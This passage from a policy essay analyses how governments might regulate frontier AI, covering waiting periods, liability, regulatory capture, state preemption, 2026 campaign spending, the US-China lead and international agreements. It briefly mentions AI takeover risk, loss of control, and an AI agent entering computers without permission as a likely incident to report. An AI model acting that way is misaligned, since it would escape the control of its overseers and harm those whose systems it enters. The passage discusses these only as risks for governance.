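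It is uncertain how much any of this would slow development. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, relays objections that the published evidence was heavily redacted and that spending on computing had grown even faster. Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, a wait would prevent little, but it would also sacrifice little, because the new model would not be much more helpful than the old one. It is a point in the rule's favour that the sacrifice would be larger when the danger was greater.

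### Unfair conduct between competitors

Existing law already covers much of the third group.

| Conduct | Existing law | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| False safety claims | The FTC Act and the Lanham Act; securities law for listed companies; California's SB 53 for claims about catastrophic risk | Promises too vague to be false |
| Concealing test results | SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of risk assessments; the EU can fine developers for giving it misleading information | No general American duty to publish every bad result |
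| Retaliation against whistleblowers | SB 53; the Sarbanes-Oxley Act for listed companies; EU whistleblower law, for breaches of the AI Act, since August 2026 | Staff who take concerns to a private evaluator or the press |
| Theft of models | The Economic Espionage Act, Defend Trade Secrets Act and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Distillation through an ordinary customer account |

Distillation is the least legally settled of these practices. A rival that distils a model through a paid account has probably broken the developer's terms of service. Whether the rival has also stolen a trade secret is much less clear, since the developer sold it the model's answers.

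A false safety claim is easier to deal with. Suppose a developer announces that independent testers approved its new model, but no tester saw the final version. Unlike "we put safety first", the announcement is a statement of fact, and the testers would know it was false. They could report it if their confidentiality agreements allowed. An FTC investigation can easily take longer than the model stays on the market, but a competitor could seek a court order against false advertising much sooner under the Lanham Act, if it could show that it was likely to lose business because of the claim.

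The ban on lying applies to every company, but the easiest way to avoid breaking it is to say little. The same is true of SB 53's penalties for breaking a framework. The ban therefore levels the playing field only if companies also have a duty to disclose.

### Broad principles or specific rules?

A legislature can write most of these prohibitions as either principles or rules. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, while a requirement to test every model for specified dangerous abilities using a specified method is a rule. According to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), rules give developers more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour would best serve its aim.

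They recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely watch how developers apply them, and urgently building regulators' skills. The law should then probably become more specific over time. Their advice depends on assumptions, including that safety practices are still immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators can judge a company's methods better than they can write detailed ones. They accept that more rules might be preferable if those assumptions are wrong.

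Close oversight is essential to their design because they also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public's. California's SB 53 adopted the flexibility without much of the oversight. The EU's approach is closer to their design.

Principles can also put a careful company at a disadvantage, because it may read "safe and secure" more strictly than its rival does. This is a good reason to use specific rules where conduct is already well understood, such as protecting model weights or reporting incidents. Schuett and colleagues agree that some requirements could be rules from the start. For the waiting period, Congress could fix the number of days and let an agency update the definition of a "much more capable" model.

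### Outright bans or conditional limits?

Sanders compares AI development to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, make a more developed argument for a ban. They argue that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so a company could pass an inadequate test and carry on with "a stamp of approval" (Common Dreams, 2026). Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, adds that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

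The best reply is that a ban on superintelligence needs a test too. A developer must know before training a model whether it would be illegal, and predicting that is at least as hard as examining a finished model. Supporters of a ban could respond by limiting something measurable, such as training compute, to well below the dangerous level. They would then ban many safe and useful models, and would have to keep lowering the limit as developers learned to do more with less compute.

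Amodei has three objections to stopping: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose the benefits, and he believes that AI can be built safely. The first depends on what other countries do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that limits on American developers would probably reduce their lead but not eliminate it. Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if everyone joined it. Such a pause would remove the first objection, so Amodei would have to rely on the other two. Amodei has promised to stop if he ever concludes that AI can't be built safely but, according to Mowshowitz, hasn't explained how he would find that out.

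Others want limits without a permanent ban. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks they should probably slow down now, until security and governance are good enough to let them slow down more sharply later. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, are less certain of the danger. They want the government to prepare ways to slow development that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. Ball supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development but warns against treating all use of AI in AI research as dangerous, since the practice is long-standing.

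The two camps differ most in what happens if the government does nothing. Amodei's waiting period ends after 90 days unless an agency extends it, so work would continue if the agency were understaffed. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill lasts until a new department has written its rules, so understaffing there would prolong it. Delay is the lesser risk if a mistake could be irreversible, but delaying a modest improvement may do more harm than it prevents. A law could let waits expire automatically below a high capability threshold and require explicit approval above it.

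## How strong is the case for and against state involvement?

Waiting periods, capability thresholds and bans would give officials new power over private companies. Supporters make four arguments for this power: AI can harm people who never bought it, developers know more about their models than anyone else, only a state can compel an unwilling company, and rules that affect everybody need democratic authority. Each argument supports some state action, though often less than its supporters want.

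### Four arguments for state action

Suppose a model has a 4 percent chance of enabling a cyberattack that costs hospitals $500 million, and a precaution costing $8 million would prevent it (the figures are invented). The expected harm is $20 million, so the precaution is worth taking. But if the developer's own expected loss, in sales and reputation, is only $3 million, it saves money by skipping the precaution.

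Regulation is one remedy for this and liability is another. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, thinks AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants product liability to discipline them instead of an approval regime. If courts made the developer pay for all the damage from the attack, its expected bill would be $20 million and it would buy the precaution. The EU will soon test a version of this idea. Its strict product liability rules, under which victims don't have to prove that the maker was careless, start on 9 December.

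In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation. Liability works better when companies know more about a risk than officials do, and it costs less to run because courts act only after someone is hurt. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm it caused, or when victims are unlikely to win a lawsuit. A developer worth $5 billion that caused $50 billion of damage could pay for only a tenth of it, and a hospital may never learn which model its attackers used. This is a good case for using both remedies for severe risks, which is Amodei's position.

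Sacks also doubts that the risks are so large. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he says there is "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe. That claim is easier to defend for loss of control than for hacking, since he described Anthropic's Mythos in the same interview as being at the level of a cyber weapon.

Developers know more about their models than regulators or buyers do, which supports a narrower kind of rule, a duty to disclose. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, observes that developers have no clear business reason to disclose some facts about how they train models, although regulators probably need them. Buyers who can't tell a safe model from a risky one also won't pay extra for safety. Disclosure would help with both problems. But this argument gives much less support to rules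 that specify exactly how to build a model, because officials start out knowing nearly as little as the public.

The state's power to compel companies is most closely tied to the level playing field, because in the two-company game a company not bound by the rules could undo the other's restraint. Karpf notes that banks have supervisors inside them, Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators, only because the government requires it. Insurers and large customers can also put pressure on a company, but the company may be able to do without them.

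However, a state can more easily make a company produce a safety document than make it act in good faith. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept a separate one as its actual policy. He doubts that a law could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game.

Democratic authority matters because no test can determine how much danger people should accept in return for faster progress. The directors of an AI company have no mandate to decide that for everyone else. Polls suggest that Americans want their government involved. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* (UA.News) cites a later CNBC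 survey in which 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules, and 32 percent did not.

Polls like these are no basis for choosing between an audit and a licence. The argument would also support a legislature's decision to regulate lightly, and it supports a statute more strongly than an order from a single official. It leaves out people in other countries, who share the risks but have no vote in American elections.

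### Capture and the cost of entry

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company that stands to gain millions from a rule will lobby hard for it, while millions of customers who would each lose a few dollars will not. One benefit he expected industries to seek was keeping out new competitors.

Later work on "raising rivals' costs", especially by Steven Salop and David Scheffman in the 1980s, explained how a company can profit from a rule it also has to obey. Suppose a rule costs a large developer $1 per customer and a small one $3, and both raise their prices by $2. If they keep their customers, the large developer gains $1 on each and the small one loses $1.

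Sacks accuses Anthropic of this kind of scheme. In October 2025 he called its lobbying a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account. The following August he called Amodei's plan for pre-release testing a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. The FTC chairman voiced a similar suspicion in the remark about "moat-digging". Karpf, who wants more public control than Sacks does, also says Amodei calls only for rules that give Anthropic an advantage.

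The charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Anthropic already assesses its models and lets outsiders test them, so making those practices compulsory would be only a small burden for it. A power to block releases would threaten Anthropic as much as any other developer. A waiting period for models that exceed the industry's best would mainly delay the leading developer, which is often Anthropic.

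The burden on smaller companies is real whatever Anthropic's motives are. Suppose complying with a law costs every developer $10 million a year:

| Yearly revenue | Share of revenue with no exemption | Cost if smaller companies are exempt up to $500 million | Cost if capped at 0.5% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | Nothing | $500,000 |
| Just over $500 million | 2% | $10 million | $2.5 million |
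| $50 billion | 0.02% | $10 million | $10 million |

An exemption like the one in SB 53 protects the smallest company, but a company just above the threshold still pays a share of revenue 100 times larger than the giant's. If its profit margin is 10 percent, compliance costs it a fifth of its profit. A company just below the threshold therefore has a reason to stay there. Frazier adds that start-ups dispute the claim that such exemptions spare them from compliance costs. The exemption also leaves a gap in the coverage of dangerous models from companies with little revenue.

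A cap on costs would solve most of these problems. In the example, the two smaller companies would pay $3 million between them, leaving $17 million of their costs uncovered. A levy of 0.034 percent of the giant's revenue could cover the rest. Small developers of dangerous models could then face the same tests as everyone else.

The best-known study of capture in American AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), found more concern about weak rules than about barriers to entry. It drew on 17 anonymous interviews, one of them with a group, held in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and other civil society organisations, and none then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Wei asked them what regulation should achieve and what the companies wanted, then showed them a list of ways to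 influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two other team members classified the answers independently.

Agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems officials discuss and how, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Ordinary advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10 and control of information in nine. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. Most interviewees didn't think American policy had already been captured.

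These counts show what a small group of experts had noticed, not how often companies did each thing. The researchers found interviewees partly through people they knew, and they finished before any American state had passed a frontier safety law. One expert doubted that developers were seeking regulatory moats, reasoning that their products had not yet succeeded commercially, but they since have. A former congressional staffer made a point that has held up better, that large companies may want the law to require what they already do so that competitors have to spend as much.

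More recent evidence also suggests that industry influence tends to weaken rules. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues examined 100 news articles and identified 249 instances of what they considered methods of capture, though they don't claim to measure how much capture occurs. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications. Industry lobbying probably helped remove the audit requirement in California, and it helped weaken the EU's code.

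Groups other than AI companies might also influence a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades. It presents pressure from groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, as a greater concern. This is consistent with Stigler's work, since part of his evidence concerned weight limits on trucks, which competed with railways.

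Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, stricter ethics rules and better access for groups outside industry. None of these would eliminate capture, but neither would having no regulation, because companies that want no rules can capture policy by preventing legislation.

### Rules written too early or too late

Legislators often have to act before they know what works. Frazier cites bills in Utah and Washington that would have made AI companions remind users, sometimes every hour, that they were talking to software. Nobody knew whether the reminders would help, and users might learn to ignore them. He complains that many state laws fund too little research into their own effects and have no expiry date.

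A compute threshold written into law can also become outdated. In October 2026 Sacks asked whether 10^25 operations still marked the frontier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said that a bill drafted by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is right that a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in four years, and many more companies will be able to afford one. Anthropic's June framework avoided most of this problem by covering only developers with high revenue or research spending. Sacks's warning would be much weaker if the October draft kept those conditions.

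Amodei argues that governments should start now because legislatures move slowly. A sceptic could reply that they will also be slow to correct a law once it is passed. Both are good reasons to set the purpose and powers in statute and let an agency update the thresholds and tests.

Expiry dates suit some rules better than others. Congress set its 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat information to expire after ten years, then let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025. A rule requiring hourly reminders could lapse for that long without much harm, but a security requirement for dangerous models should probably stay in force while Congress reviews it.

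Flexible standards also require officials who can judge technical claims. The former staffer told Wei that debating companies on technical details feels like "you're just losing". If the agency is weak, a flexible standard may come to mean whatever the companies say it means. A government with little expertise should therefore begin with incident reports, disclosure and its own testing.

### When the state has interests of its own

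A government can't regulate AI neutrally when it also buys AI, competes with other governments and has political opponents. In 2026 Anthropic had two serious disputes with the Trump administration, which could act against the company without a frontier AI statute.

The first began with a contract that let the Defense Department use Anthropic's Claude models but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept a similar term, and Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March, Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk. The department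 then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the department had acted unlawfully under one of the laws. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

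On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the decision under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why the two rulings are compatible. The first law requires a bad motive on the supplier's part, while the second, as the majority read it, requires only that the department's fear be reasonable. The government cited an agency where Claude would not answer researchers' questions, and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required a bad motive.

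The appeals ruling bars Claude from Pentagon work, including work done by contractors, but not from other government work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending two days later, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

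Any customer can refuse a product whose restrictions it dislikes, but the department went further by also stopping contractors from using Claude in their work for it. The department may have had a genuine operational concern and also wanted to punish a critic. Such mixed motives are difficult to police, because an official can defend the decision by citing the operational concern even if the real reason was punishment.

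The other dispute concerned the export controls of June 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' warning. It could not check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. The company believed officials were reacting to a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

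Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. According to Frenkel and Swanson in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*, he reserved the right to reconsider. The Economist, in an article that Hindustan Times republished, wrote that the government was "making up the rules as it goes along" to control access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest models. The Economist also expected America and China to restrict access for economic and strategic reasons as well as for safety.

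These cases are a strong argument against giving officials broad discretion, but a weaker one against a statute, which could limit that discretion by listing the permitted grounds for blocking a model and requiring written reasons, a deadline and court review. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) relays a Reuters report that senators from both parties were negotiating a bill before the midterms that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in court. A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the homeland security secretary suspend or shut down AI products, and it would need similar limits.

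Sacks predicts that a federal AI department would use its approval power to suppress "disinformation", creating a censorship state. Amodei's plan allows the government to block models on only four safety grounds, but a company waiting for approval might still give in to the government on an unrelated matter to avoid a delay. A firm deadline for decisions is therefore as important as a short list of grounds. Congress would also have to restrict the government's older powers, or a commerce secretary could bypass the new procedure by sending another letter.

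### Should federal law be a floor or a ceiling?

A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. If Congress required one outside test before release, Illinois could keep its yearly audit under a floor but would lose it under a ceiling.

The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* argues for a single national approach because states might otherwise either cut rules to attract AI companies or use them to extract favours. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and about 11 percent became law. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a critic of state regulation, told Reason magazine that 50 separate transparency laws might "actually make models less legible". Sacks also wants one national rulebook.

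Frontier developers face a smaller burden than those numbers suggest, because many of the bills concern other matters, such as synthetic media and consumer protection, and the three main state laws on frontier safety share definitions. A bidding war is also less likely if a state's law applies to any company that sells its models there, because a company could not avoid the law by moving elsewhere.

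Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, argues that states working in parallel will find ideas that a single regulator would miss. He wants a federal floor for national security and other risks that Congress is best placed to handle, but he objects even to the three-year limit on state laws in the proposed Great American AI Act. Amodei also favours a floor, and Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with him on frontier safety but would accept national rules for more ordinary subjects, such as deepfakes and content labels.

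A stricter state law binds every competitor that does business in the state, so a level playing field doesn't require a federal limit on how strict state laws can be. Companies have a better case against duplicate paperwork. Congress could require every state to accept the same incident report form and definitions while letting states set stricter safety requirements.

Whether Congress preempts state AI laws may depend more on votes than on these arguments. The Carnegie Endowment notes that an attempt to restrict state AI laws failed in the Senate in July 2025. LawAI, a legal research group, says that Republicans would normally need a deal with some Democrats to pass such a restriction. From January, Democrats will need some Republican senators to pass a safety law, and those senators may ask for preemption in return.

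### Political spending in 2026

AI companies and their backers spent heavily to influence who would write these laws, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results shortly after the election, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* gives the amounts raised.

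| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Light federal rules in place of state ones | Stricter rules, with room for the states |
| Best-known donors | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
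| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

A CNBC count of federal filings up to 20 October gives lower totals, about $34 million for Leading the Future and $39 million for groups that want stronger safeguards. The count stops two weeks before the election and covers only spending on federal candidates. The Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are independent of the groups, and that undisclosed donors gave millions of dollars to the pro-regulation side. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

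Smaller participants included Meta, which launched its own super PAC in 2025, partly to oppose state regulation, and Guardrails Alliance, which opposes candidates backed by the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against two candidates who lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent about $8 million opposing him, and Anthropic's allies spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the June primary 39 percent to 35. Afterwards, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million under pressure from OpenAI employees. Public First also helped Scott Wiener win his House seat.

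It is hard to tell what the money achieved. Leading the Future won more of its races partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. In Florida it spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then endorsed state AI regulation. But donors may gain access to a politician even if they can't control his vote. Access is probably more useful to opponents of regulation, because blocking a bill in Congress is easier than passing one.

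Spending on both sides doesn't make the contest fair. Technology money largely financed both networks, and Anthropic helped elect people who may vote on a bill it drafted. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring companies to disclose which legislative text they wrote and which campaign groups they funded.

### Which objections would rule out any state role?

Hardly anyone in this debate wants the state to stay out completely. Even product liability, which Sacks proposes as an alternative, depends on public courts that can force companies to pay damages.

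The objections about compliance costs, outdated thresholds and preemption are about how rules are designed, and Congress can address them by capping costs, letting an agency update the thresholds and leaving room for state laws. Regulatory capture is also mainly an objection to particular designs, especially those that let companies write the tests or choose the testers. It is a weaker argument against state involvement in general, because companies can also use their influence to keep rules weak.

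A broader objection is that officials may not know enough to improve on a company's own decisions. If they could never learn enough to do so, detailed safety rules would do more harm than good. Even then, the state could require companies to report incidents and disclose test results, which would help officials learn.

The risk that officials will serve the state's own interests is the objection that comes closest to applying to every form of state involvement, because officials can abuse almost any power over a company, even the power to inspect it. But in 2026 officials used procurement and export laws against Anthropic without a general AI statute. Leaving frontier AI unregulated would not remove those powers, so the objection is a better argument against giving officials broad discretion than against involving the state at all.

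If severe harm is very unlikely, an expensive licensing system isn't worth its cost. This objection could defeat the case for special frontier rules, though not the case for ordinary liability. It is fairly weak for cyberattacks and stronger for dangers that nobody has yet observed. For those dangers, cheap reporting duties are easier to justify than a ban.

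## What if some competitors answer to another government?

A waiting period passed by Congress would bind OpenAI and Anthropic but not the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Critics say such a rule could hand China the technical lead, investment or users that American companies would otherwise keep. The likelihood of each loss depends on what the rule covers.

Companies can't easily escape a rule on sales by moving abroad, because it also applies to foreign companies that sell in the country. But a rule on training or internal use doesn't apply to a foreign company that trains its models in its own country. The objection is therefore stronger against the limits on pace that Amodei and OpenAI now favour than against release tests.

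It also assumes that falling behind China would be worse than going too fast. That is plausible for hacking and military uses, where one country can use a better model against the other. The assumption is less convincing for loss of control, because an uncontrollable system might hurt Americans just as badly if an American company had built it.

### How far ahead are American models?

Most published estimates put the American lead at three to eight months. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It measured the gap by finding when an American model had first matched each leading Chinese model's score. That spring the US government's testing office, CAISI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, while DeepSeek had estimated three to six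 months in its own technical report.

The choice of tests explains some of the difference. CAISI included private tests, which developers can't easily tune a model to pass. Release dates also distort the comparison, because American companies often use their strongest models internally before selling them. If an American developer holds a model back for three months and its Chinese rival releases at once, a measured gap of five months would really be eight months.

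These estimates predate the models of summer 2026, so the gap may have changed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He does not give a figure for the gap.

### Six weeks once, or six weeks every time

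Suppose American developers lead Chinese developers by 26 weeks, and both need 26 weeks of work for each new generation of models. A rule then delays the Americans by six weeks, while the Chinese continue as before.

| American generations since the rule began | Lead after a single delay | Lead with a delay in every cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 2 | 20 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 3 | 20 weeks | 8 weeks |
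| 4 | 20 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 5 | 20 weeks | 4 weeks behind |

The single delay uses up less than a quarter of the lead. The repeated delay uses up all of it in a little under three years, or in about a year and a half if each generation takes 13 weeks of work instead of 26.

The table assumes that Chinese developers learn nothing from American ones. If each six-week delay also slows them by three weeks because they depend on American ideas, the lead lasts twice as many generations. A thief who copied an American model's weights could erase the lead immediately. A company that uses a delay to protect its weights, as Anthropic says it is partly doing, might therefore preserve more of the lead than it loses by waiting.

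Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also said that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. But a delay that long would erase a six-month lead unless something else changed, such as Chinese developers slowing down too or losing access to chips.

### Chips and downloads

The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and it tightened the rules in November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

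TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Nvidia's H200 is the best chip Chinese buyers can get under licence, and that they are ordering few. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributes this to China's effort to build its own chips, and says it is probably many years behind. If he is right, export controls could protect the American lead for some time, and American developers could accept longer delays without losing it.

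However, controls only limit a rival's computing power. They can't make the rival test its models, and they invite retaliation. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that China could again restrict rare earth exports, which would end the two countries' trade truce.

Open-weight models are a problem for national rules of almost every kind. An American company can download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers, with no foreign seller involved. Congress could ban cloud providers from hosting untested models, but that wouldn't affect copies on private machines. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the weights.

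### Carrying a rule across a border

Governments can make compliance a condition of market access, as the Montreal Protocol did for trade in CFCs. Foreign companies must then comply or lose customers. This works best on companies that need those customers. It cannot constrain a model that a Chinese developer sells only at home or that a military uses in secret.

EU rules can spread even if no other government adopts them, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the Brussels effect. The AI Act covers any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A company is unlikely to train a second frontier model just for Europe, so if it changes its training to comply with the Act, it will probably change it for everyone. But it can limit other safeguards to European users, or keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with an image-reading Llama model in 2024. No Chinese company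 was on the Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to its code of practice.

Under mutual recognition, a test done in one country counts in another, so companies do not have to repeat it. Britain and Australia took a step in this direction in May 2026, when their institutes agreed to share research and develop common testing practices, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. Accepting each other's test results would go further. Either arrangement makes rules cheaper to follow among friendly countries but does not affect developers elsewhere.

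Restraining AI development inside China would require China's consent, most obviously through a treaty, and other countries would want to verify its compliance. Thorsten Jelinek, a governance researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin and the Taihe Institute in Beijing, suggested a modest version of such a treaty in *A global pact to keep AI in check* (The Irish Times, 2024). He based it on the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Under his proposal, governments would tell each other what their AI models could do without handing over the models.

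The race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh lead to different conclusions about whether knowing a rival's capability encourages restraint. Jelinek has the narrower aim of avoiding dangerous surprises.

A limit on pace would need more intrusive checks. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could compare the snapshots with the developer's account of its training runs. But they would need to know where the chips were, and they could miss improvements that require little computing.

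### What China requires of its own developers

China regulates its AI developers. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under the accompanying technical standard, a developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

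Much of China's regulation of AI content is political censorship, since the rules forbid anything that incites people to subvert the state. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Complying takes Chinese developers time and money, so American developers are not competing against unregulated rivals.

The 2023 rules do much less about the dangers that worry Amodei. They exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, and they don't require tests for loss of control. Official guidance from September 2025 discusses that risk but isn't binding. Still, China already requires companies to get official clearance before launching a service, so it probably has the administrative power to enforce a safety agreement if it wants one.

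### The talks between Washington and Beijing

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely, though only the American one uses the term "super intelligence". The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

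Bessent said on about 10 November that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. By early December there was no clear public record of a separate formal round of the dialogue.

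The incident channel is the most concrete part of the agreement, but both governments still have domestic work to do on it. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gets into computers in either country without permission.

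No US federal statute requires companies to report such incidents, and California's SB 53 might not cover a break-in that hurt nobody. The US government could therefore promise to warn China about an incident that no company was required to report to US officials. A federal reporting duty would fix this, and would be useful even if the dialogue with China failed.

### Britain's compact and the other proposals

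Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain chairs it in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can intervene;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
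- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

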